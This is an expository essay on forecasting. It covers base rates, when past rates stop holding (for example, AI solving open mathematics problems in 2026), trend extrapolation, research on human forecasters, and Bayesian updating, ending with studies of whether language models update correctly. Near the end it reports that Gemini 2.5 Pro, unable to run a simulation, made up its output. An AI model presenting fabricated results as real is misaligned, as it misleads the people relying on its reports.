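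A platform's past share of Yes outcomes can still be a reasonable starting point when the forecaster knows nothing else. Murphy tested a baseline without a language model, which gave each dataset question the past share of Yes outcomes for its source and type. It scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, against 59.6 for the Cassi system of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy's own system, which searches the web and keeps a running summary of its evidence, scored 62.7. Giving that system the same past shares made almost no difference, because its searches found better data. Fitting a separate correction for each source did not clearly improve its main model's overall results.

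### When the old rate stops holding

Even when a count covers the right cases and has no selection problem, it can mislead because the process behind it has changed. Mathematics in 2026 is an extreme example. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in about six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

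The old record therefore contains at most 31 solutions in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate, a forecaster in early June 2026 would have expected 0.46 solutions in the next six months, or about a 0.5% chance for each problem. The share actually solved was about 70 times higher. Forecasting 0.5% for all 100 problems would have earned a Brier score of 0.317, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

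The old rate measured how fast human mathematicians, a group whose size and methods changed slowly, solved famous problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that a typical result took three hours of ordinary computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. Using a model to attempt thousands of problems at that price is a different process from having a few specialists work on each problem for years.

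The new rate also depends on the class. The 372 results are 9% of the problems OpenAI posed, but only 63% of those results are full solutions, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. OpenAI had earlier reported 45%. Applying djbinder's 32% to the 68 remaining problems would be just as risky. The easier problems were probably solved first, just as the serious companies went first in the listing example, which would lower the rate, though improving models would raise it.

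Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, stayed near the past rate of solutions. Mathematicians solved one of the seven between 2000 and 2025. Counting that as one year in 26, Laplace's rule gives about 7% a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The constant-hazard formula converts both forecasts to annual probabilities, which can be compared with the 7%.

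| Forecast | Stated chance | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Top forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | about 10% |

The questions differ in wording, and the experts probably expected the chance to grow over time, so their figure for 2026 would be below 6%. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

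### Trends as an outside view

Forecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2022 a tournament on existential risk collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four questions all concern one technology, so the errors are closer to one independent error than to four and are weak evidence about superforecasters' general skill.

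The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Adding some extra progress to every technology forecast would have made these errors worse.

Extrapolating a trend is as much an outside view as counting past events, since both ignore the details of the case, so the outside view itself is not to blame. The forecaster simply takes a quantity's past growth, rather than its past levels, as the reference class. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the algorithm.

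To extrapolate, a forecaster has to choose a trend, which raises the same problem as choosing a reference class. Todd writes that AI progress sped up after 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. For example, Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

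The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster adds points or multiplies. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 10% after three more years, while doubling each year gives 32%. Todd had been thinking in points, and later concluded that doubling was the better description. Doubling cannot continue up to 100%, so near the top a forecaster needs a curve that flattens.

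Trends also work only for things that someone has measured for long enough. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) compares two well-known scenarios of AI's future with what happened, and finds that their technical forecasts mostly held up while many of the political and cultural ones failed. One of them, *AI 2027*, forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the main ones still compete. There was no graph of past centralisation to extrapolate. Even in mathematics, the FrontierMath trend did not directly give a rate for open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas, and put the chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027 at 7%. Forecasting the event from the benchmark took a judgment about causes, which is an inside view.

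### Testing for a change before trusting a count

A forecaster can begin by comparing the latest cases with the older ones. For example, FDA's first-review approval rate for standard applications jumped to 68% in fiscal year 2024, from about 53% in the years just before. If the true rate were still about 53%, a year with 80 applications would have that many approvals less than 1% of the time. But the year drew attention because it stood out among nine, and the chance that at least one year in nine would look so unusual is about 5%. The jump is therefore reason to suspect that the true rate rose, but not proof. The formula for small counts gives a forecast between the two rates. If the older years count as 80 cases at 53%, adding the 2024 results gives 60%.

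The same test would have given an early warning in mathematics. At the old rate, three or more solutions among the top 100 problems in six months would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so there was no need to wait for 32. The previous record of four in one year was no sign of change, because a steady rate would produce at least one such year in 34 about 40% of the time.

A jump in the count can also come from better record-keeping. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those problems had been solved years earlier. To estimate the rate of new solutions, a forecaster needs the date of each proof rather than the date the website was updated.

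A forecaster can sometimes see the cause of a change in a rate before the number of cases reflects it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. One solution is weak evidence about a rate, but this one showed that a new kind of solver could now handle such problems, which was a reason to doubt that the earlier record was still a good guide.

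Repeated revisions in one direction are another warning, because a forecaster who has used all the available evidence cannot know which way the next revision will go. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys about a year apart. Forecasts made with other methods also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends.

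Language models are especially prone to this problem because their training data stops at a certain date. A model whose training data ended in early 2026 would have learned that famous open problems are almost never solved. It has to search for recent cases to detect the change, even when the base rate from its training data looks solid.

When the tests are inconclusive, the forecaster can put a probability on the change itself. Suppose that in June 2026 someone thought there was a 20% chance that mathematics had entered a new period, in which 10% of the top problems would be solved within six months. With the old rate of 0.5%, the forecast for each problem would be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.4%. If nothing had changed, this higher forecast would have worsened the Brier score by about 0.0004. In fact, it would have improved the score by 0.012, from 0.317 to 0.305. The gain is small because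 both the 20% and the 10% were far too low, but it is about thirty times the loss if nothing had changed.

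## How far to depart from the base rate: evidence from human forecasters

A base rate that fits the question is only a starting point. In the drug example, the base rate was about 75%, and a forecaster who learns that the main trial showed no survival benefit has to decide whether to lower the estimate to 70% or to 30%. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, first in planners estimating how long a project will take and more recently in thousands of volunteers forecasting world events.

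### Plans and projects

In the 1970s Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision making. He asked the members how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Yet the expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

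Kahneman and Lovallo told this story in 1993 to explain what goes wrong with the inside view. People who think through the steps of a project expect each one to go to plan, because any particular mishap is unlikely. But if a project has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going to plan, there is only a 36% chance that all of them will. The record of past projects includes the effect of every kind of delay, even those nobody would think of.

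Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured this error in 1994 by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took about 55. In a later experiment, students who recalled how long past assignments had taken were still too optimistic because, like the curriculum expert, they did not use what they knew. Students who also had to connect that experience to the task at hand were not too optimistic.

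Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for how far to depart from the base rate. The forecaster starts at the average of the reference class and moves towards the estimate for the specific case by a fraction of the distance equal to the correlation between past estimates and results, so the forecast moves further when past estimates have been more reliable. (A correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.) If similar software projects take 24 months on average, the team's plan estimates 12, and past plans correlated with actual durations at 0.4, the forecast is 24 + 0.4 × (12 − 24), or about 19 months.

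Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, made the outside view a routine part of budgeting. In a sample of 258 transport projects, he and his colleagues found that costs exceeded plans by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport adopted a method he had developed with the consultancy COWI. Planners look up how far similar projects overran their budgets, then add enough to their own budget to reduce the risk of an overrun to a level they accept.

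The first project to use the method was a tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The consultants who reviewed the plan used the record of rail projects to calculate that £357 million would have an even chance of being enough and £400 million an 80% chance. The line opened in 2014, three years late and on a somewhat different route, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices.

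The outside view had moved the estimate in the right direction, but the £400 million budget covered only about a quarter of the overrun. One result does not discredit the method, since one project in five should exceed a budget with an 80% chance of being enough. The reviewers had also warned that their figures were probably too low, because the record they used measured overruns from the decision to build, and this project was at an earlier stage, when costs have further to rise.

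It is unclear how much of this carries over to forecasting events. Planners err mostly in one direction, partly because some promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. Adding the average overrun corrects for deception as well as optimism. Someone forecasting a coup or a court ruling usually isn't seeking approval for a project, so their errors may be smaller and may go either way.

### Training people to use comparison classes

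The best evidence on how well people forecast events comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which in its first year randomly assigned about 2,400 volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) reports that probability training encouraged people to use reference classes and to average their estimates when they had several. Other volunteers learned to imagine a wider range of scenarios, and a control group had no training.

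The training grew into a checklist called CHAMPS KNOW, in which C stands for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. The other letters cover habits such as hunting for information, updating, learning from past mistakes and knowing the rules of the institutions involved. In Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), *Developing expert political judgment*, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group, consistently across four years. That would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to between 0.188 and 0.178, a gain of one to three points on the Brier Index.

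That is a large improvement for an hour of training, but it can't be credited to comparison classes alone, because forecasters learned about them as part of a longer checklist. Chang and colleagues left it to later work to find out which parts helped. They did find that people who more often reported using comparison classes were more accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive" because it relies on boxes that people ticked after making their forecasts.

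A side experiment in the fourth year suggests that displaying the checklist in a rationale is different from using it. The project judged some trained forecasters on how well their rationales followed the checklist instead of on their accuracy. Those who worked alone wrote 62 words per rationale, compared with 46 for other trained forecasters working alone, but were no more accurate. Those in teams also wrote more and were, if anything, slightly less accurate. In a regression over all four years, judging forecasters this way had a small benefit, less than half that of training and about a fifth that of working in a team.

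### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked for comparison classes in forecasters' rationales. One of their examples is a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between June 20 and September 30. One forecaster reasoned from the leader's character, writing that "when Kim feels ignored he goes to great lengths" to get attention. Another noted only that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The researchers count the first rationale as an inside view and the second as an outside view.

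To find such rationales automatically, they trained a simple classifier on 200 rationales, two from each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without. The classifier relied on words such as "last", "year", "average" and "data", and its scores correlated at .52 with those of human readers. They then compared each forecaster's average score with that person's accuracy.

In the Good Judgment Project's data, a classifier's measure of how much forecasters used comparison classes in their writing correlated with accuracy at .32, higher than any other text feature measured. In a separate 2019 tournament with 485 paid online workers, the correlation was .18. In the project's fourth year, forecasters' own reports of using comparison classes correlated with accuracy at only .15, against .33 for the classifier. Good forecasters seem to mention the past more often, but a classifier based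 on words like "last" and "average" cannot distinguish a sound base rate from a badly chosen one.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 rationales from the same tournament. They used only yes-or-no questions, kept only the first rationale each person wrote on a question, and dropped those under ten words. The median length was 35 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as causal reasoning, confirmation bias and attention to the deadline.

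Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%. Three of the patterns bear directly on the choice between the inside and outside views:

- *Inside View* means that the forecaster considers only the dynamics of the current question, without asking what past events or precedents could add.
- *Statistical Reasoning* means that the forecaster uses past occurrences or data, for example by forming a comparison class, applying basic statistics or building a model.
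- *Statistical Causal Blend* means that the forecaster takes a statistical perspective and also considers at least one current or future cause.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues combined the pattern scores into a single measure of quality using LASSO, a type of regression that weights each pattern and drops those that add too little to the others. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the data and used them to predict accuracy in the rest. The combined measure correlated with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters over a season. Older methods of text analysis, including the 2022 classifier, reached .06 and .39 when combined in the same way.

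| Pattern | Weight for forecasters | Weight for single forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast matches the written argument | +0.046 | +0.023 |
| Attention to the time left | +0.032 | +0.001 |
| Statistical Reasoning | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Statistical Causal Blend | 0 | 0 |
| Causal Reasoning | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| Extreme Confidence | 0 | −0.019 |
| Inside View | −0.027 | 0 |
| Oversimplification | −0.036 | −0.005 |

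The weight of −0.027 means that forecasters who scored one standard deviation higher on Inside View, which reflects ignoring precedent, had a predicted accuracy 0.027 lower if their other scores were the same. That is a modest difference on a scale where the average was 0.13 and the ninth of forecasters with the worst combined scores averaged −0.19. Statistical reasoning was associated with almost no gain in predicted accuracy.

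Combining the two views may still be useful even though the blend got a weight of zero. LASSO tends to drop a pattern that overlaps with others, and any rationale that blends the views also scores on Statistical Reasoning and avoids the Inside View penalty. Taken one at a time, none of the analytical patterns, including the blend, correlated negatively with accuracy. The weights are consistent with the idea that the largest gain comes from looking at precedent at all and that more elaborate statistics add less, but they cannot confirm it, partly because so few rationales contained any statistics.

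The scores are fairly robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed well with GPT-4o's on Statistical Reasoning, though less well on some other patterns. The weights also worked on a separate study, with correlations of .16 for forecasts and .46 for forecasters. Its questions resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so leakage does not explain the result. But GPT-4o's scores changed a lot when it judged one pattern at a time instead of all 60 together, so they are relative judgments.

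### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

People who mention base rates may forecast well for other reasons. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years. The more accurate ones tended to have higher cognitive ability, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Such people would probably check the deadline, read more news and look up precedents. Using base rates could then be a sign of a careful forecaster without contributing much to accuracy.

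The 2026 data contain a hint of this. Over a season, the 2022 comparison-class classifier still had a .28 correlation with forecasters' accuracy, the strongest of any older measure. For single forecasts, no older measure's correlation exceeded .03. Some drop is inevitable because a single outcome depends heavily on luck. North Korea launched a medium-range missile on October 2, 2019, two days after the question closed, so a forecaster who had given a high probability scored badly.

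But luck also affects the combined measure, which fell only from .51 to .19, while the classifier's correlation fell by a factor of at least nine. If citing a comparison class improved the particular forecast, the drop would probably have been smaller. Citing comparison classes seems instead to be a sign of someone who forecasts well in general. This inference is not secure, because a classifier that counts words is unreliable on a 35-word text and becomes more reliable when averaged over a season. The accuracy measures also differ, since only the seasonal one rewards people for updating their forecasts.

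The tournament assigned forecasters to training at random, which helps separate the effect of a reasoning habit from the traits of the people who have it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had received probability training with 199 who had not. The trained group scored higher on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Statistical Causal Blend, so the training changed how people explained their forecasts. But the two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 against −0.13 (p = .89).

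This result is compatible with the gain of 6 to 11% that Chang and colleagues found. With groups of about 200, the true effect could be as large as a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. Trained newcomers also did better in the second season, though not by a statistically significant margin, and the advantage disappeared in the third and fourth. The larger analysis is better evidence that training helps. The smaller one suggests that people can learn to write about base rates without becoming noticeably more accurate.

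A person's rationale, like a model's, may not show what drove the forecast, and it can also mislead readers. In the fourth season, other forecasters rated rationales for usefulness and for how well they applied the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. These ratings correlated at .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, while the language model's combined score on the same texts correlated at .23. The ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of a rationale's word count, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. Readers evidently give long, fact-filled explanations more credit than they should.

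### One name for many methods

Studies that find a benefit from "the outside view" use the term for different things. In the 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the term originally meant forecasting from reference classes, but that people had also come to use it for extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or crowds, correcting for someone's bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds strange. Kokotajlo objected that the evidence for reference classes does not support all of these uses, yet they gain prestige from the shared name. Kokotajlo recommended naming the specific method instead of using the term.

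The forecasting research has the same problem. The North Korea rationale that counted as an outside view included the year of the last launch but no rate. About 19 months had passed since that launch, and the question covered a little over three months, so Laplace's rule gives about 13% if the count starts after the launch. Starting the count in 2016 includes a long series of tests and gives a rate several times higher. The pattern Statistical Reasoning covers a base rate, a simple average and a full statistical model, and its score does not show which one a forecaster used.

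Where the 2026 study separates the methods, they do not look equally useful. Agreeing with a teammate's point, a form of deference, had a weight of +0.025 for forecasters, compared with +0.004 for using polls and +0.001 for statistical reasoning. These weights do not show that deference works better than statistics, because only people in teams could agree with teammates, and teams, which included all the superforecasters, were more accurate anyway. But the weights do support Kokotajlo's view that each method needs its own evidence.

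There is good reason to keep the term "outside view" for a general habit of mind, since all the methods it covers bring in information from beyond the details of the case and so protect against being swayed by a vivid story about it. Kahneman and Tversky's original idea of "distributional" information was also broader than a count of past events. For reporting a particular forecast, though, Kokotajlo's advice is better. A 20% forecast attributed to "the outside view" could rest on 40 past meetings or on a market price, and a reader needs to know which before deciding how far to depart from that figure.

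### Starting outside, then adjusting

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner popularised the rule of finding the base rate first, then adjusting it for the details of the case. The training in the tournament studies taught this order along with many other things, so none of those studies isolates its effect.

One argument comes from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number comes first. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median answer was 25%, and when it stopped at 65, the median was 45%. If people adjust too little from any starting point, they should start from a sensible one.

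But anchoring also makes the rule hurt accuracy when the case-specific evidence is strong. Suppose a forecaster always moves only 60% as far as the evidence warrants. If they start from the central bank's base rate of 20% and the governor's promise justifies 90%, they stop at 62%, which worsens their expected Brier score by 0.28² = 0.078. If instead they start from a first impression of 90% and a vague promise justifies only 30%, they stop at 54%, which worsens the score by 0.24² = 0.058. Which starting point is better depends on how often the evidence is strong. On geopolitical tournament questions, most of which end with the status quo intact, the base rate is usually the better place to start.

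Karvetski, Huang and colleagues also scored whether forecasters' rationales named a baseline and then moved up or down from it for a reason other than the passage of time. Forecasters who moved up more often were somewhat more accurate (r = .15), although the researchers had expected the opposite because earlier research on business forecasts had linked upward moves to optimism. This fits the rule, because these forecasters had a starting point and departed from it. However, neither direction of adjustment had any weight in a regression that included the other patterns, and the baseline could be a teammate's forecast as well as a historical rate.

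The size of later revisions was a stronger sign of accuracy. Among 990 forecasters in three seasons, those who changed their forecasts by smaller amounts were more accurate (r = .57). Only accuracy in the previous season was a better predictor (r = .70). Small changes don't necessarily cause accuracy, since someone whose first forecast was good has less to correct. A forecaster who copied the habit and moved only from 20% to 25% after the governor's promise would be wrong.

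None of this shows how far to move in a given case. In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, Jackisch (2026), who works at a methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a rule for intelligence analysts, who often have secret information about a case but must give their customers a single probability. The analyst writes down a base rate and an inside-view probability, then rates how much confidence the evidence deserves. The rating depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise, and how predictable this kind of event is. The higher the confidence, the further the final probability moves from the base rate.

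In its simplest form, this is Kahneman and Tversky's correction with confidence in place of the measured correlation. Suppose the base rate for the drug is 75%, and an analyst who focuses on the missing survival benefit thinks the chance is 40%. If the evidence deserves a weight of 0.8, the forecast is 75 − 0.8 × 35, or 47%. With a weight of 0.3, it is about 65%. Jackisch calls the contribution a rule of practice rather than new mathematics, and the abstract includes no mention of a test of whether the rule improves accuracy.

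The rule shows where analysts disagree. Two analysts who answer 47% and 65% may agree about the base rate and about what the trial suggests, and differ only in how much they trust the trial. Without the three separate numbers, they might argue about points on which they already agree.

The rule's weak point is that a person has to judge the confidence. In the 2026 tournament data, Extreme Confidence, which covers rationales that state flatly what will or will not happen, had the largest negative weight for single forecasts. If analysts who write this way rated their own evidence, the rule could let them depart furthest from the base rate, though they should depart least. The evidence is mixed, since a closely related pattern, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible, had a positive weight (+0.011). Jackisch's four criteria are meant to tie confidence to the evidence rather than to the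 analyst's feelings, but they leave room for error. For example, an analyst could count ten articles that repeat one official's remark as a large quantity of evidence, although together they are worth about as much as one.

The rule can also count the base rate twice. If the analyst reached 40% by starting at 75% and adjusting for the trial, the 40% already reflects the base rate, and moving back toward 75% gives it too much influence. In the central bank example, someone who correctly arrives at 90% and then applies a weight of 0.7 ends up at 69%, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.044. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they measure the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate.

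A forecaster with enough resolved questions can estimate how much weight to give the inside view relative to the base rate. Suppose that, over many questions with a base rate near 20%, the inside view gave about 90% and the event happened 60% of the time. Raising the forecast above the base rate was right, but 90% was too high. The weight on the inside view that would have given the best Brier score is (60 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 0.57. A language model could estimate such a weight from its own past forecasts if it recorded its base rate and its inside-view probability separately before combining them.

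## Updating on evidence about the case at hand

A weight like the 0.57 in that example shows how much trust a forecaster's inside views have deserved on average. It does not measure the strength of a particular fact. Bayes' rule does, and it is easiest to use with odds, the chance that an event will happen divided by the chance that it will not. A probability of 90% equals odds of 9 to 1. The rule is:

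new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not.

Suppose an imaginary parliament has passed its budget on time in 90 of the last 100 years, and this year a party in the governing coalition threatens to vote against it. Coalition parties made such threats in 9 of the 90 years with an on-time budget (10%) and in 6 of the 10 years without one (60%). The likelihood ratio is 10/60, or 1/6. Multiplying the prior odds of 9:1 by this ratio gives 1.5:1, so the probability of an on-time budget falls from 90% to 60%. Counting the years gives the same answer, because the budget passed on time in 9 of the 15 years with a threat.

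Only 40% of threats led to a late budget, although 60% of late budgets followed a threat. A forecaster who remembers only the second figure will expect this budget to be late.

The same likelihood ratio moves a forecast by a different number of percentage points depending on the starting probability. A ratio that lowers a 90% forecast to 60% lowers a 50% forecast to 14%, and a 99% forecast only to 94%.

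A forecaster can also use the rule to check a forecast, by calculating the likelihood ratio it implies. In the central bank example, raising the probability from a base rate of 20% to 90% because of the governor's statement moves the odds from 1 to 4 to 9 to 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 36. If governors made such statements before 72% of cuts, that ratio requires them to have made the statements before only 2% of meetings without a cut. If they made them before 6% of those meetings, the ratio is 12 and the forecast should be 75%.

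### Double counting and decisive evidence

Evidence that defines the class must not count again as evidence about the case, as with the survival result in the drug example. If the forecaster had built the class from the 15 years with a threat, the base rate would already be 60%, and applying the ratio of 1/6 would count the threat twice and give a forecast of 20%.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the evidence is normal for the class. Suppose that, in the drug example, FDA reviewers send the company a list of questions. Although the list sounds like bad news, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 if reviewers question nearly every applicant, because the 78% who won approval at first review got such lists too. News about a case should move the forecast only if it is better or worse than usual for the class at that stage.

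Repeated reports can also make the forecaster count evidence twice. Suppose a second newspaper reports the coalition party's threat. If the two reports were independent, the forecaster could apply the ratio of 1/6 a second time, and the probability would fall from 60% to 20%. If both papers quote the same unnamed official, the second report would have appeared whether or not the budget was going to pass, so its ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 60%. If the second paper got confirmation from a different official in the same party, the ratio is somewhere between 1/6 and 1, and the forecaster needs to estimate it given that the first report exists. A ratio of 1/2 would give 43%.

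Pieces of evidence in court cases can also depend on each other. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built a test from the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and marked these dependencies. In one trial, Ann Griffiths testified that George Gowens had torn a banknote from her hand and that she had not been drunk. Both statements rest on her word, so together they are much weaker evidence than statements from two witnesses.

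Some evidence is so strong that the choice of reference class barely matters. Suppose the speaker of the parliament announces that there will be no budget vote until after the deadline. If such an announcement is 500 times less probable when the budget will pass on time than when it will not, a 90% forecast falls to 1.8% and a 50% forecast falls to 0.2%. The 40-point difference in base rates therefore changes the final forecast by less than two points.

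The base rate still matters if the news of the speaker's announcement could be false. With a 5% chance that it is false and uninformative, the forecast is 0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 6%. Most of that comes from the chance that the news is false, so checking the source helps more than refining the reference class.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of decisive evidence in a 1954 book comparing clinicians' judgment with statistical formulas. An equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible forecaster would abandon the 90% estimate, even if nobody in the data behind the equation had a broken leg.

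Meehl otherwise favoured formulas, and later research showed why the example is dangerous. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts could overrule a formula, and concluded that experts see too many exceptions. In one line of research, Lewis Goldberg's simple formula for telling psychotic from neurotic patients by personality test scores was right for 70% of 861 patients. The 29 judges who used the same scores averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. Judges improved when they could see the formula's answer, but they would have done better by always following it.

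Overruling a good formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where it is overruled. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in 15, including 5 of the 10 where it was wrong. The expert corrects 5 errors and adds 10, so the number of correct answers falls to 85. When the base rate is 90%, an exception is more likely than not to be right only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1/9. The coalition party's threat, at 1/6, is too weak to justify an exception, but it is a good reason to lower the forecast to 60%.

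Suppose a forecaster gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema. Staying at 90% when a broken leg has lowered the true chance to 2% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.88², or 0.77. Dropping to 10% because of a sore ankle, when the true chance is still 80%, worsens it by 0.49. The first error is larger, but sore ankles are much more common than broken legs. To tell the two kinds of evidence apart, a forecaster can check how often the same fact turned up in past cases where the event happened anyway, as it often does when people have sore ankles.

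### Testing whether models update correctly

The economist David Grether proposed a formula that separates two ways of getting an update wrong:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

When both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 underweights the base rate, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, and a β below 1 underweights the evidence. In the budget example, where the right answer is 60%, setting α to 0.5 gives 33% and setting β to 0.5 gives 79%. Setting both to 0.5 gives 55%, because the errors nearly cancel. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster updates correctly, and a test has to vary the base rate and the evidence separately.

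In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 could neglect base rates in simple, classic puzzles, for example by guessing a person's job from a stereotyped description while ignoring how many people do each job. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested three models that are also now old, including GPT-4o-mini, on a mix of judgment problems, some of them about base rates. Adding a misleading cue shifted the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on average.

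In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) found better results with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 420 conversations with each model, they described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked how likely it was that the man was the doctor. GPT-4o typically answered 73% and Claude 67%. They then said that one of the two had performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery, so that they could compare the second answer with what Bayes' rule gives from the model's own figures.

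The models came close to Bayes' rule, but this was an easy test of base rates. In at least 99% of the conversations, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the right answer 100% whatever the starting estimate. Claude answered 100% in all 210 conversations when it estimated the shares first, but its typical answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

Vitali and Banaji also found that the models condemned a person for saying that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. They call this hypocrisy because the models had used the same base rates. But if no nurse performs surgery, as the models had answered in the hospital task, both the man and the woman are doctors and the claim is wrong. The models' low accuracy ratings fit their own figures, though this doesn't explain why they also rated the claim unfair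 and unintelligent.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a harder calculation but left less to judgment. They invented a world with eight classes of protein and told each model the starting probability of each class and exactly how likely each class was to produce each laboratory result. The model chose an experiment, saw the result and gave new probabilities, up to six times. The models also played Twenty Questions with animals, and the researchers compared each model's probabilities with what Bayes' rule gave from the model's own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal.

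Five open models that had to answer immediately did not follow Bayes' rule in either game. By the end, they gave the right answer over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian player did. The newer models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. When three of them could reason before answering, their errors in the protein game almost disappeared, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian player. Most of the remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. In a version too complex for an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to use a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the output. With a Python tool, it wrote the simulation and matched the Bayesian player.

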